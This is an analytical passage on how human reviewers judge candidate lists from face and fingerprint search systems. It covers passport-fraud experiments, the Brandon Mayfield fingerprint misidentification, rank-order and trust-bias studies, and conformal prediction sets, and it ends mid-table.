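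The specialist examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong people. When the applicant was absent, they made about 25 percentage points fewer errors than the other groups, and when the applicant was present, they chose a stranger about 20 points less often. They overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did. Only seven examiners took part, so the true average accuracy of such specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 85%. The experiment also doesn't show whether training made them better or whether people who are good at the job stay in it.

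### Signs that the search made the task harder

In older experiments, researchers assembled the sets of faces themselves. One that White and colleagues cite used ten photographs per set, all taken on the same day as the probe, and people were wrong about 30% of the time. The years between passport photographs can explain why people failed to recognise an applicant who was on the list, but not why they so often picked somebody when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues conclude that software searching an enormous database finds closer look-alikes than researchers do when choosing from a small one.

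Another result from the passport experiment suggests that lists are harder to judge when the software has more similar faces to choose from. Participants were right on 52.3% of lists for applicants who were not white and 48.1% of lists for white applicants, mainly because they picked fewer wrong people for the applicants who were not white. Face-matching studies more often find that people do worse with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more potential look-alikes for a white applicant. The result is only suggestive because the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the algorithm may also have been worse at choosing close matches for other groups.

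White and colleagues propose halving the algorithm's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the whole system, software and reviewer together. This correction is rough because the 48% figure combines results from two kinds of list, and an agency needs to know separately how many frauds its reviewers miss and how many honest applicants they pick out.

### Newer algorithms and longer lists

The algorithm in this experiment is now badly outdated. In tests at the time, it put the right person among the top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. The best algorithms now rank the right person first in almost every search with good mugshots. But the researchers themselves placed the applicant's photograph on the lists, so the software's failures to find people did not affect the results. People made the errors, and a newer algorithm would not make the strangers on a list look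 less like the applicant.

*Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a later study, recreated the task using photographs of 17,607 consenting passport holders. Because passport officers had performed poorly on average, it examined which staff should review the lists.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested the effect of list length on inexperienced reviewers and then on experienced ones. With lists of 100 photographs, both groups made more false alarms and fewer correct identifications, took longer and felt less confident. The size of the effect varied with the operational context.

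A simple calculation shows why length could increase false alarms. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any one look-alike, independently of the others. The chance of rejecting every one of *k* look-alikes is then 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times:

| Look-alikes on the list | Chance of rejecting all of them | Chance of accepting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
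| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Real lists are easier to judge, because candidates further down resemble the probe less. Reviewers can also become stricter when they see a long list. But a stricter reviewer will reject the right person more often, and a reviewer searching through 100 faces has more opportunities to overlook him.

Reviewers in Heyer and colleagues' study reached their correct answers quickly. Their response times suggest that those who had not found a match by then started guessing, and the guesses were often wrong. An identification made after a long search may therefore deserve more suspicion than a quick one, although some difficult matches do take time.

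A short list may leave out the right person, who could rank just below the cutoff. That was a serious risk with the algorithms of 2015. With the best current algorithms and good photographs, the right person ranks first so often that extending the list to 100 adds almost only strangers. The best length is less clear for a blurred still. The algorithm may rank the right person far down, which favors a longer list, but the reviewer also has the least detail for ruling out the strangers on it.

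### Why a wrong choice does not show itself

A candidate list looks like a police line-up, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from several people, but a line-up contains only one suspect. The others, called fillers, are people the police know to be innocent, so if the witness picks one, the police know the witness has made a mistake.

*Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) applied the idea to crimes caught on camera. Investigators usually compare the footage only with a photograph of the suspect. Yuen's participants compared it with six photographs, one of the suspect and five of people who were not suspects.

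Suppose reviewers judge 100 sets of photographs that do not include the culprit, and pick somebody from 60 of them. If each set is a line-up of one innocent suspect and five fillers, and all six look equally like the culprit, about 50 of the 60 picks will be fillers. The police know the fillers are innocent, so they can discard those picks and will have good reason to distrust the other ten. If each set is a candidate list, all 60 picks are people who might have committed the crime, as far as the police know. The police cannot tell from the results that these are 60 mistakes rather than 60 successful searches. An agency could change this by adding known innocents to its lists.

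A candidate list also differs from a police line-up in how people get onto it. Police normally put a suspect in a line-up because other evidence points to that person, whereas a candidate is on the list only because the search found a resemblance to the probe. A reviewer who confirms that resemblance therefore tells the police less than a witness who picks out someone they already suspected.

Hidden mistakes may also explain why years of service made no difference in the passport office. A reviewer who overlooks a fraudulent applicant will probably never hear about it. A specialist may later clear an applicant whom the reviewer wrongly flagged, but the reviewer learns from this only if somebody tells them. White and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have improved by discussing faces with one another and hearing how their decisions turned out.

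### When the right person is rarely on the list

White and colleagues put the applicant on half of their lists so that they could measure accuracy in a short session. Real passport fraud is much rarer, and one estimate puts it at 1 application in 400. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, even if the search always found the earlier passport.

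Reviewers could not keep their laboratory habits under those conditions. If they picked somebody from 40% of the lists without a true match, they would flag about 160 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. They have to become much stricter, and signal detection theory gives the best criterion. If *p* is the share of comparisons that are true matches, and C_fp and C_fn are again the costs of a false positive and a false negative, it is:

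c = ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × C_fp/C_fn ] / d′

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, like Ana in the earlier example, and each list counts as a single comparison. If 1 list in 400 contains a match and missing a fraud is as bad as flagging an honest applicant, the best criterion is 3.0. The reviewer would then be right almost every time but would catch only about 2% of the frauds. If missing a fraud is 100 times as bad, the best criterion is 0.7. The reviewer would then catch 62% of the frauds but flag about 18 honest applicants in every 400, so only about 1 flag in 30 would be correct.

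Some loss of detection is therefore the right response to rare targets. But reviewers may miss more matches than the costs justify, because they see every day how rare matches are but not how much harm a missed one does. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, studied a similar problem in people who check identity cards. Screeners become more likely to miss somebody else's card when visitors rarely present one, and psychologists think a shift in the criterion is one cause. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people were worse at detecting false cards when only 10% of the cards were false. They expect that passport reviewers may do substantially worse at work than in the experiment.

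Users drift towards whichever answer is more common. At a door or a border, nearly everyone carries their own ID, so screeners lean towards "match". A reviewer looking for duplicate passports almost never sees a true match, so has reason to lean towards "nobody here". A detective whose searches often succeed would come to expect a match on every list, and would be least prepared for a list of only look-alikes.

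### The fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent digital images of them to other countries through Interpol. The FBI matched one of the prints to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published its investigation of the error in 2006.

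An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features of the print, places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Software then looked for similar arrangements in databases that held the fingerprints of over 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield's print had the fourth-highest score. He was on file because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985, on a charge that was later dropped. According to the Office of the Inspector General's chronology, Green decided that Mayfield's print matched and, following normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates. Green knew only an identification number and which finger had made the print.

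The Madrid print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in the database, so the correct answer was to reject all 20 candidates. But one candidate, Mayfield, had a print very similar to Daoud's. Green charted 15 points of agreement between the Madrid print and Mayfield's, and other FBI examiners later used ten of those points to identify Daoud. The investigators found no report of such a close resemblance between prints from two people. They warned that searching so many records tends to bring up the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner".

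The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. After finding ten real similarities, Green began to see more in blurred parts of the print, guided by what he could see in Mayfield's. He also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, each time making the print more like Mayfield's. The investigators called this use of Mayfield's print circular reasoning. Daoud's prints later showed that four of the five readings Green changed had been correct.

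The two prints also differed visibly. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's at all, and Green explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger. FBI rules allowed an identification only if the examiner had a valid explanation for every difference. The investigators found each of Green's explanations plausible by itself but thought he needed too many of them.

Several people could have caught the mistake. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match, knowing that Green had already made it. A unit chief agreed. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities, but neither completed an examination. On 13 April, Spanish police reported that their own comparison had found no match, and two days later the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". By then the examiners had learned that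 Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if Mayfield had seemed less suspicious.

FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent two weeks in jail. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also identified the print as Mayfield's. Spanish police then named Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

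Reviewers disagreed about how much the verification procedure was to blame. Members of an international panel of experts said that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The inspectors found no compelling evidence of this, partly because Moses was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues and made the same mistake. But Moses knew what the FBI had concluded, and later said his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he found eight matching points. His error shows that the resemblance could mislead someone outside the FBI, but not what an examiner would have decided without knowing that others had already declared a match.

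The inspectors also rejected the suggestion that the examiners had trusted the software too much. Green had searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, and the software had given him 20 candidates to choose from. Unlike people showing automation bias, the examiners relied on their own comparison, but the search had found a print similar enough for them to mistake it for a match.

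Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified fingerprint examiners, told the inspectors that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and that all but one had started with a database search, as Mayfield's had. This does not give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct identifications that also came from searches. The FBI's latent print examiners alone made about 1,200 identifications from searches between 1999 and the inspectors' report.

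### How often examiners accept a look-alike

Koehler and Liu (2021), in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches*, measured how examiners perform on prints that resemble each other this closely. They placed two pairs of look-alikes in a compulsory test for examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. In each pair, examiners would find eight points that agreed before finding one that did not. According to Moses, many American laboratories were comfortable with eight matching points.

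Examiners wrongly declared a match in 17 of 107 answers on one pair (15.9%) and 27 of 96 on the other (28.1%), or 21.7% overall. Koehler and Liu found from written comments that the examiners who made the error had often not noticed any important difference. A smaller number had noticed one and explained it away, as Green did.

The result comes from only two pairs, so it is weak evidence about look-alikes in general. Following Chinese practice, the test also discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive", which probably led some who were unsure to report wrong matches.

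A newer and much larger test found far fewer errors. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues gave 156 practising examiners prints paired with results from the FBI's current database (*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, 2025). Each examiner's 100 pairs included 20 from the same finger and 80 from different people. The examiners did not know this mix (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026).

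| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Different sources | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues were concerned that the current database would lead to more false matches because it is larger than the one searched in 2004 and returns closer look-alikes. They found no increase over an earlier FBI study, and suggest that the precautions some laboratories take with search results may be working. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* gives the earlier study's rates as 0.1% for false matches and 7.5% for misses.

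The two tests measured different things. Hicklin and colleagues' 0.2% is an average over many pairs, most of them presumably easier to tell apart than Koehler and Liu's. The examiners in Hicklin's study could also decline to decide, and did so for 30% of the pairs from different people. The passport reviewers had to choose within 18 seconds, so trained examiners with unlimited time might make fewer mistakes with faces.

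The 0.2% is also a rate per comparison, and a search can return 20 candidates. If that rate applied equally and independently to each candidate, an examiner who compared all 20 would wrongly identify someone in about 4% of searches for people not in the database. The true figure could be well below 4%, because one participant made most of the study's false matches.

No two examiners in Hicklin and colleagues' test made the same false match, so a second examiner judging those pairs independently would probably have caught the errors. Misses were harder to catch this way, because a different examiner repeated 15% of them. In the Mayfield case, four experienced people accepted the same wrong print, and at least two of them already knew that the first had called it a match.

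## How rank order affects a reviewer

White and colleagues shuffled the photographs in their passport test, so participants could judge only by the faces. Police systems usually show candidates in order of score, so the reviewer has reason to expect the right person near the top. The reviewer may then spend less time on the lower candidates, or skip them, and miss the right person if he is among them. The reviewer may also require less resemblance from the top candidate than from the others. This lower criterion, in signal detection terms, produces false matches at the top of the list.

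### A model from web search

Engineers who work on web search have studied position closely, because search companies use people's clicks to improve their rankings. Their basic model is the examination hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) traces to eye-tracking studies. It multiplies two probabilities:

chance of a click = chance that the user examines that place × chance that the result is relevant

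In this version, a low place costs a result clicks only because fewer people look at it. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, describe an extended version that adds *trust bias*, the tendency to find a result more relevant because it is near the top. For a result in place *k*:

P(click) = θₖ × [ εₖ⁺ × γ + εₖ⁻ × (1 − γ) ]

Here θₖ is the chance that the user examines the result at place *k*, and γ is the chance that the result is relevant. Among examined results, εₖ⁺ is the chance that a relevant one looks relevant, and εₖ⁻ is the chance that an irrelevant one looks relevant. Trust bias makes εₖ⁻, and usually εₖ⁺, higher near the top of the list. Vardasbi and colleagues report that this version fits clicks better than the basic one.

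On a candidate list, γ becomes the chance that a candidate is the right person. The two ε values become the share of same-person pairs and the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls a match, with separate values for each place. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, with a criterion of −0.5 at the top of the list and +0.5 at the bottom:

| Place on the list | Right person accepted, if in this place | Stranger accepted, if in this place |
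|---|---|---|
| Top, always examined | 93% | 31% |
| Bottom, always examined | 69% | 7% |
| Bottom, examined 60% of the time | 41% | 4% |

An agency can require reviewers to examine every candidate, which moves the bottom place from the last row to the row above it. The rule would not change how much resemblance reviewers require at each place.

### What people do when the order is wrong

People may click the top search result because it is the best one or because it is at the top. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) separated these explanations by secretly changing Google's results. Students at Cornell University searched for the answers to ten questions while a camera tracked their eyes. When the results were in their normal order, students looked at the top two about equally often but clicked the first far more. For some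 students, the researchers swapped the top two. Judges who saw the results in random order rated which looked more useful.

In the swapped condition, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first 15 times out of 16 when the judges preferred it, but chose the second only 7 times out of 17 when the judges preferred that one. The students responded to relevance, but not enough to overcome the order. Only five people in this condition produced usable eye-tracking data, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

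Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank on Web*, moved the best result to different positions on a page of ten results. They recorded whether each of 18 people looked at it and whether they clicked it. In some tasks people searched for a particular website, and in others for a piece of information.

| Place of the best result | Website tasks: looked | Website tasks: clicked | Information tasks: looked | Information tasks: clicked |
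|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

The difference between what people looked at and what they clicked was clearest in the information tasks. When the best result was in second place, 17 of the 18 people looked at it but only 6 clicked it. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people trusted the search engine's ranking over their own judgment. This explanation fits the website tasks less well, because people could recognise the right answer from its description and usually clicked it even in second place. Rank may therefore have more influence when the evidence is harder to judge.

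*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated an earlier experiment from *In Google we trust*, in which Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues had found a strong preference for higher results even when their descriptions were less relevant. The new study, of 25 students in Germany, found less trust in the ranking. Position still influenced what the students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance determined what they clicked. Students who saw the results in the normal order spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the results page. Those who saw them in reverse order spent 37.6 seconds, and seem to have noticed that the top results were poor and kept looking.

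The evidence that people look less at lower results is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trust the top result over their own judgment. Trusting the top result is also more reasonable in web search than in identification. Someone who opens a useless page can try another in seconds, and several pages may contain the answer. In a fingerprint search, only one person left the print, and a detective who pursues the wrong candidate may not discover the mistake.

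### Fingerprint examiners who thought it was casework

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested how a candidate's rank in a list from an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) affected 23 qualified fingerprint examiners. The examiners received the lists through the software they used for remote casework and did not know they were in a study. This matters because people who know that a list is a test may check it more evenly than they would at work.

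The researchers chose 160 marks (prints of unknown origin) of medium or low quality, because clear prints leave less room for outside influence. A NIST algorithm searched for each mark in a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints and returned 10 candidates for half the marks and 20 for the other half.

Dror and Wertheim then made five versions of each list. One did not contain the true print. The others had it at the top, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions for the same mark, so the researchers could compare how examiners judged the same pair of prints at different positions in the list.

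Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons. Of the 55,200 comparisons in total, 1,832 involved the true print. Examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and call each one an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. In the search-engine model, this rule makes the chance of examination 100% at every rank, but rank could still affect how carefully examiners looked and how much resemblance they required.

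The table shows how often examiners failed to identify the true print, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive.

| Place of the true print | Not identified |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Low | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

These differences were not statistically significant (p = .336). If position had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about a third of the time. Examiners missed the true print almost exactly as often at the top of the list as at the bottom. With about 460 comparisons at each position, the study was large enough to detect a large difference, but not necessarily one of a few percentage points.

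### Time and quick comparisons

The true print's place in the list did affect how long examiners took. They spent longest on the true print when it was at the top, even though the times for the bottom place also included the extra clicks needed to submit the list. They also spent less time per comparison on lists of 20 than on lists of 10.

Dror and Wertheim interpret the longer times as a sign that examiners expected to find the match at the top. But an examiner who opens a new list also has to become familiar with the mark, and the software may have counted that time towards the first comparison. Later comparisons would then be quicker even if the examiner ignored the ranking.

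Examiners were more likely to miss the true print when they compared prints quickly, and the effect of its rank depended on their speed (p = .007). In quick comparisons, they missed it more often if it was ranked below first. Dror and Wertheim conclude that a low rank leads examiners to hurry, which leads to misses.

The statistical model behind this conclusion also has a less convenient implication. The table shows what its published coefficients predict at three comparison times.

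| Comparison | Predicted misses, true print below the top | Predicted misses, true print at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50% | 40% |
| Intermediate | 29% | 29% |
| Slow | 15% | 21% |

Dror and Wertheim write that a candidate's position in the list matters less when examiners take longer. According to their coefficients, the effect reverses, and examiners do worse with top-ranked candidates in slow comparisons. This explains how position could matter in quick comparisons without much changing the total number of misses. The reversal may be partly a product of fitting straight lines to the data, but the top position's advantage in quick comparisons could be too.

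The researchers randomly assigned each candidate's place in the list, but examiners decided how long to look, and place affected that decision. A quick comparison at the top may have involved an unusually easy print, while quick comparisons lower down were routine. The difference between them could therefore come from the prints as well as the ranking. An experiment could test this by giving examiners a fixed time for each candidate.

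### False matches at the top of the list

Examiners wrongly identified someone in 49 comparisons, or 0.09% of the total. Most of these errors involved candidates in the first two positions on the list, and the link between position and error was statistically significant for both list lengths.

In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had reported more than one identification on the same list. Examiners knew that only one candidate could be the source, so Dror and Wertheim treated these cases as possible clerical errors, such as clicking a button twice. When they repeated the analysis with only the other 12, those errors also clustered near the top of the list, but the link with position was significant only for lists of 10 (p = .007) and not for lists of 20 (p = .090). The researchers were reluctant to discard the 37 errors, since an examiner who expects a match may also click carelessly.

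Trust in the ranking may explain why false matches clustered near the top of the list. But the wrong prints were still in the algorithm's order, so the highest-ranked one was usually the most like the mark. An examiner who never noticed the ranking would therefore also make most false matches near the top.

Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong print when the true one was lower on the same list. They argue that if resemblance alone caused these errors, examiners would make them only on lists without the true print, because the true print would look most similar whenever it was present.

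This reply is inconclusive. The true print does not always look most like a poor mark, since pressure and movement distort the ridges. Examiners failed to identify the true print 26% of the time even when it was at the top, so a wrong print could easily have seemed more convincing to some of them. They also judged each candidate in turn. An examiner who had already accepted a look-alike would have had a reason to reject the true print later, because two people could not have left the same mark.

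The true print's lower position is also weak evidence in itself. If a wrong print is in first place, the true print has to be below it. The same is usually true for a wrong print in second place, because the researchers put the true print first in only about a quarter of the lists that contained it.

The strongest examples also disappear when the possible clerical errors are removed. On the lists of 20 that included the true print, examiners made four false matches, all with prints ranked above the true one. In each case the examiner had reported at least two identifications on the list, so all four count as possible clerical errors and are not among the 12 errors that remain. On the lists of 10 that included the true print, the link between errors and list position was not significant with the possible clerical errors (p = .087) or without them (p = .100).

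### What the reordered lists add

To separate the effect of rank from that of resemblance, researchers need to put the wrong prints in random order as well. Dror and Wertheim did this for some lists in two further experiments, which used new prints and also changed the scores. On a reordered list, chance determined which print appeared beside a high score.

In the second experiment, the odds that examiners missed the true print were about 1.5 times as high on reordered lists as on lists in the original order (p = .004). Reordering usually moved the true print down from a high position, so this result supports the view that the display affects examiners' decisions. But reordering also lowered the true print's average score from about 2,940 to 1,540, so the experiment can't show whether examiners responded to its position or its score.

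Changing the scores without changing the order had less effect. Dror and Wertheim raised the highest scores and lowered the lowest on some lists. This did not significantly change the number of misses (p = .186), and they concluded that ranks influence examiners more than scores do.

The 31 false matches in the second experiment again clustered at the top of the lists. However, the analysis combined reordered lists with lists in the original order, where the top prints were still the most similar. It did not test whether false matches clustered at the top of the reordered lists alone, which would best distinguish errors caused by trust in rank from errors caused by resemblance.

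Another result from these lists is hard to reconcile with either explanation. If rank and resemblance both encourage false matches, examiners should make fewer errors when the closest look-alikes are moved away from the top. But on lists of 10, they made more false matches when the order was random (p = .025), and on lists of 20 the order made no significant difference. There were only 16 errors on the lists of 10 and 15 on the lists of 20, so a few careless decisions could have produced the pattern.

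The third experiment varied the true print's position in the list, the order of the list and the scores together. Examiners missed 15.6% of the true prints, and the miss rate did not depend significantly on the print's position (p = .884) or on whether the list was in its original order (p = .568). Position also did not significantly affect how long they looked at the true print (p = .299). They spent longer on prints with higher scores, the reverse of the earlier finding that ranks matter more than scores.

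In a more complicated analysis of the third experiment, several combinations of place, score and time predicted misses, some in the opposite direction to the researchers' predictions. Dror and Wertheim built this model by starting with many possible effects and removing those that did not improve the fit, a method that can easily pick out chance patterns. The simple comparisons are better evidence, and they do not replicate the first experiment's result for time or the second experiment's result for misses.

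### How later authors describe the fingerprint study

Some later authors describe these findings as much clearer than they are. In the introduction to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, an experiment on faces, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write that the fingerprint researchers randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often called the top print a match, whether or not it was one. They cite the 2012 journal version of the fingerprint study.

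In the first experiment, which produced the finding about time, the researchers moved only the true print and left the wrong ones in order. Examiners identified the true print about 74% of the time, whether it was at the top or the bottom of the list. Wrong prints at the top attracted more false matches, but they also looked more like the mark.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* cites the same research to support its claim that a candidate's position and score can both influence examiners. This is a reasonable warning, and the Dutch police are considering whether to hide scores and shuffle lists. But the evidence that scores affect examiners' conclusions is weak, and an effect on how long examiners take appeared in only one experiment.

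### Scores beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka, psychologists at Towson University, recruited 149 adults online who had no training in face comparison. They asked them to compare a surveillance photograph of a robber with photographs of three candidates, supposedly found by face recognition software. The candidates' photographs came from the internet and showed people who looked somewhat like the robber but were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

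Each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The researchers randomly assigned the faces to the scores and told participants that a higher score meant the software had found a closer resemblance. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three or nobody.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who chose somebody |
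|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Candidates with lower scores received lower ratings, but participants chose them almost as often. Of the people who chose a candidate, 38 chose the one with the highest score and 37 the one with the lowest. In total, 74% of participants chose an innocent person, but the result gives no reason to think the scores determined which one.

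Scores may affect how similar two faces seem to people without changing whom they accuse. Similarly, scores changed confidence but not sensitivity in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. A moderate effect on choices is also possible, because with 110 choices, the true share for the face with the highest score could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%.

Even the effect on ratings may not come from the scores. The candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first, followed by those with 90 and 84. People may give higher ratings to the first face they see, or become stricter as they go through a list. Randomly assigning the faces rules out the explanation that one man looked more like the robber, but separating the effect of the score from the effect of position would have required showing the scores in random order.

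### A criminal record beside a face

In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with biographical information. One candidate had previous convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The three faces always appeared in the same order, and the researchers assigned the information at random, so a face's position could not explain the results.

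| Information shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 84 people who chose somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A criminal record had a strong effect on choices. The differences in ratings were smaller and, taken together, were not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .058). Participants may have used the record as evidence of guilt without thinking that the faces looked more alike. A previous conviction can be relevant to who committed a robbery, but it doesn't make two photographs more likely to show the same person. If a reviewer uses the record to choose a face and a detective then treats it as further evidence, the record is counted twice.

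The choices also suggest that many people read the information carelessly. Twenty-two participants accused the man who was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these participants noticed the prison sentence but not its dates, and took it as a sign of guilt. Only 21 of the 149 participants met the researchers' standard for an attention check, but the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

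Comparing the two tasks cannot show that biographies influence people more than scores do. The score task used only white faces and the biography task only Black faces, and 69% of participants were white. Most participants were therefore judging faces of another race in the biography task, which may have made them rely more on information other than the face.

In the peer reviews published with *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, one reviewer also objected that each participant judged only one list of each kind. Participants had no chance to learn how reliable the software was, as a daily user might. None of the lists contained the robber, so the experiment could not show whether an accurate score would have helped people find him.

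### When it makes sense to follow the ranking

A reviewer who looks longest at the top candidate may be using the ranking well, because the top candidate deserves the most attention if the algorithm usually puts the right person first. Dror and Wertheim made rank unrelated to whether a candidate was the right person, which was necessary to find out whether examiners use the ranking. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether using it does more harm than good when the algorithm is accurate.

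The value of a top rank depends on how often the search succeeds. In *Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions*, Gardner, Kelley and Neuman (2021) studied casework at one American crime laboratory, where 22% of the prints entered in the database led to a potential identification. Suppose there is also a 22% chance that the true print is on a list of ten, and that when it is, it ranks first 95% of the time. *Toward better AFIS practice* uses the 95% figure to illustrate an accurate system.

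| | Top candidate | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the source before the examiner looks | 20.9% | 0.12% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 99% certainty | 375 | 81,000 |

A reviewer who wanted to be equally sure of every identification would need much stronger evidence for a candidate lower on the list, so accepting a weaker resemblance in the top candidate is not always a bias. But a reviewer who always accepted the top candidate would identify the wrong person in about four searches out of five.

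A search picks out prints that look alike, so eight matching points on a top-ranked print are weaker evidence than eight on the print of someone police suspected before the search. The rank and the resemblance are largely the same evidence, so an examiner should not count them as separate reasons to believe the prints match.

A print's rank does not belong in an expert's conclusion, even when it makes sense to follow the rank. An examiner who accepts less resemblance because a print ranked first has included a prior probability in the conclusion, and Lindley's division of work leaves that probability to the court.

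A rank is more informative when the reviewer also knows how far the top candidate's score is above the second. The FBI Laboratory's validation studies, described in *Next Generation Identification system*, found that this gap was the best sign that the top fingerprint was the true match.

### How far down the list to look

The same figures show how much work it takes to check the lower candidates. In 1,000 searches, 209 true prints would be in first place and 11 lower down. A laboratory that stopped whenever the first candidate matched would still have to check the other nine candidates on 791 lists. That would take about 7,100 comparisons, or roughly 650 for each of the 11 true prints lower down. This might be too much work for a minor theft but well worth doing for a murder.

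A fingerprint newsletter from Noblis (2025), an American research organisation, describes a laboratory that, faced with a large backlog of low-priority cases, compared the value of reviewing 20 candidates with that of reviewing 10. The FBI Laboratory has reduced the number of candidates its examiners compare as its algorithm has improved.

A laboratory could mislead itself if it uses its own past results to decide how carefully examiners should check the lower places on a candidate list. If examiners hurry through those places, they will miss some of the matching prints there, and the records will show that nearly all matches come from the top. The laboratory may then decide that the lower places don't need much attention. Search companies have the same problem when they learn from clicks, because users don't click on results they haven't looked at.

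Search engineers can correct for rank order by giving more weight to clicks at positions that users seldom examine. If users look at a position half the time, each click there counts twice. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that this reweighting can't correct for trust bias, because users' trust in the ranking also adds clicks that a result did not deserve. Their method also subtracts an estimate of those extra clicks. To make a similar correction, a laboratory would need to know how many of its top-ranked identifications were wrong, which its casework records rarely show.

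Tests with prints of known origin avoid this problem. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarises one in which examiners made no false identifications and, when the search had returned the true print, missed it only twice. They reported no match for 41% of the test prints, although the source of every one was in the database. Almost all of those misses occurred because the search had not returned the true print, so paying more attention to the lower candidates would not have prevented them.

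## Displays and procedures meant to improve the reviewer's judgment

An agency can change what its reviewers see, the order in which they see it and who checks their answers. Shorter lists and reviewers chosen for their tested ability have done well in tests with candidate lists. Most of the evidence for other remedies comes from experiments with pairs of faces or pictures of everyday objects, and some are still only proposals.

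### Lists that grow with uncertainty

A list of ten candidates is needlessly long when one record stands out, and it may be too short when many records look alike. A *prediction set* is a list whose length varies with the system's uncertainty. It contains the right answer at a stated rate, called its *coverage*. Developers usually build these sets by *conformal prediction*, which requires no assumptions about the shape of the score curves.

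Suppose an app distinguishes five white-flowered plants, and its developers want each set of candidates to have an 80% chance of containing the right species. They take nine photographs that they did not use to train the app, each showing a known species. For each one, they subtract the probability that the app gave to the right species from 1, so a high result means the app did badly. From lowest to highest, the results are 0.04, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.35, 0.52, 0.78 and 0.91.

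The cut-off is the *k*th smallest result. With *n* calibration photographs:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × coverage, rounded up

Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest result is 0.78. The app therefore lists every species that it gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. The table applies this rule to two new photographs.

| Species | Probability, clear photograph | Probability, blurred photograph |
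|---|---|---|
| Cow parsley | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Hemlock | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Wild carrot | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Hogweed | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ground elder | 0.01 | 0.02 |
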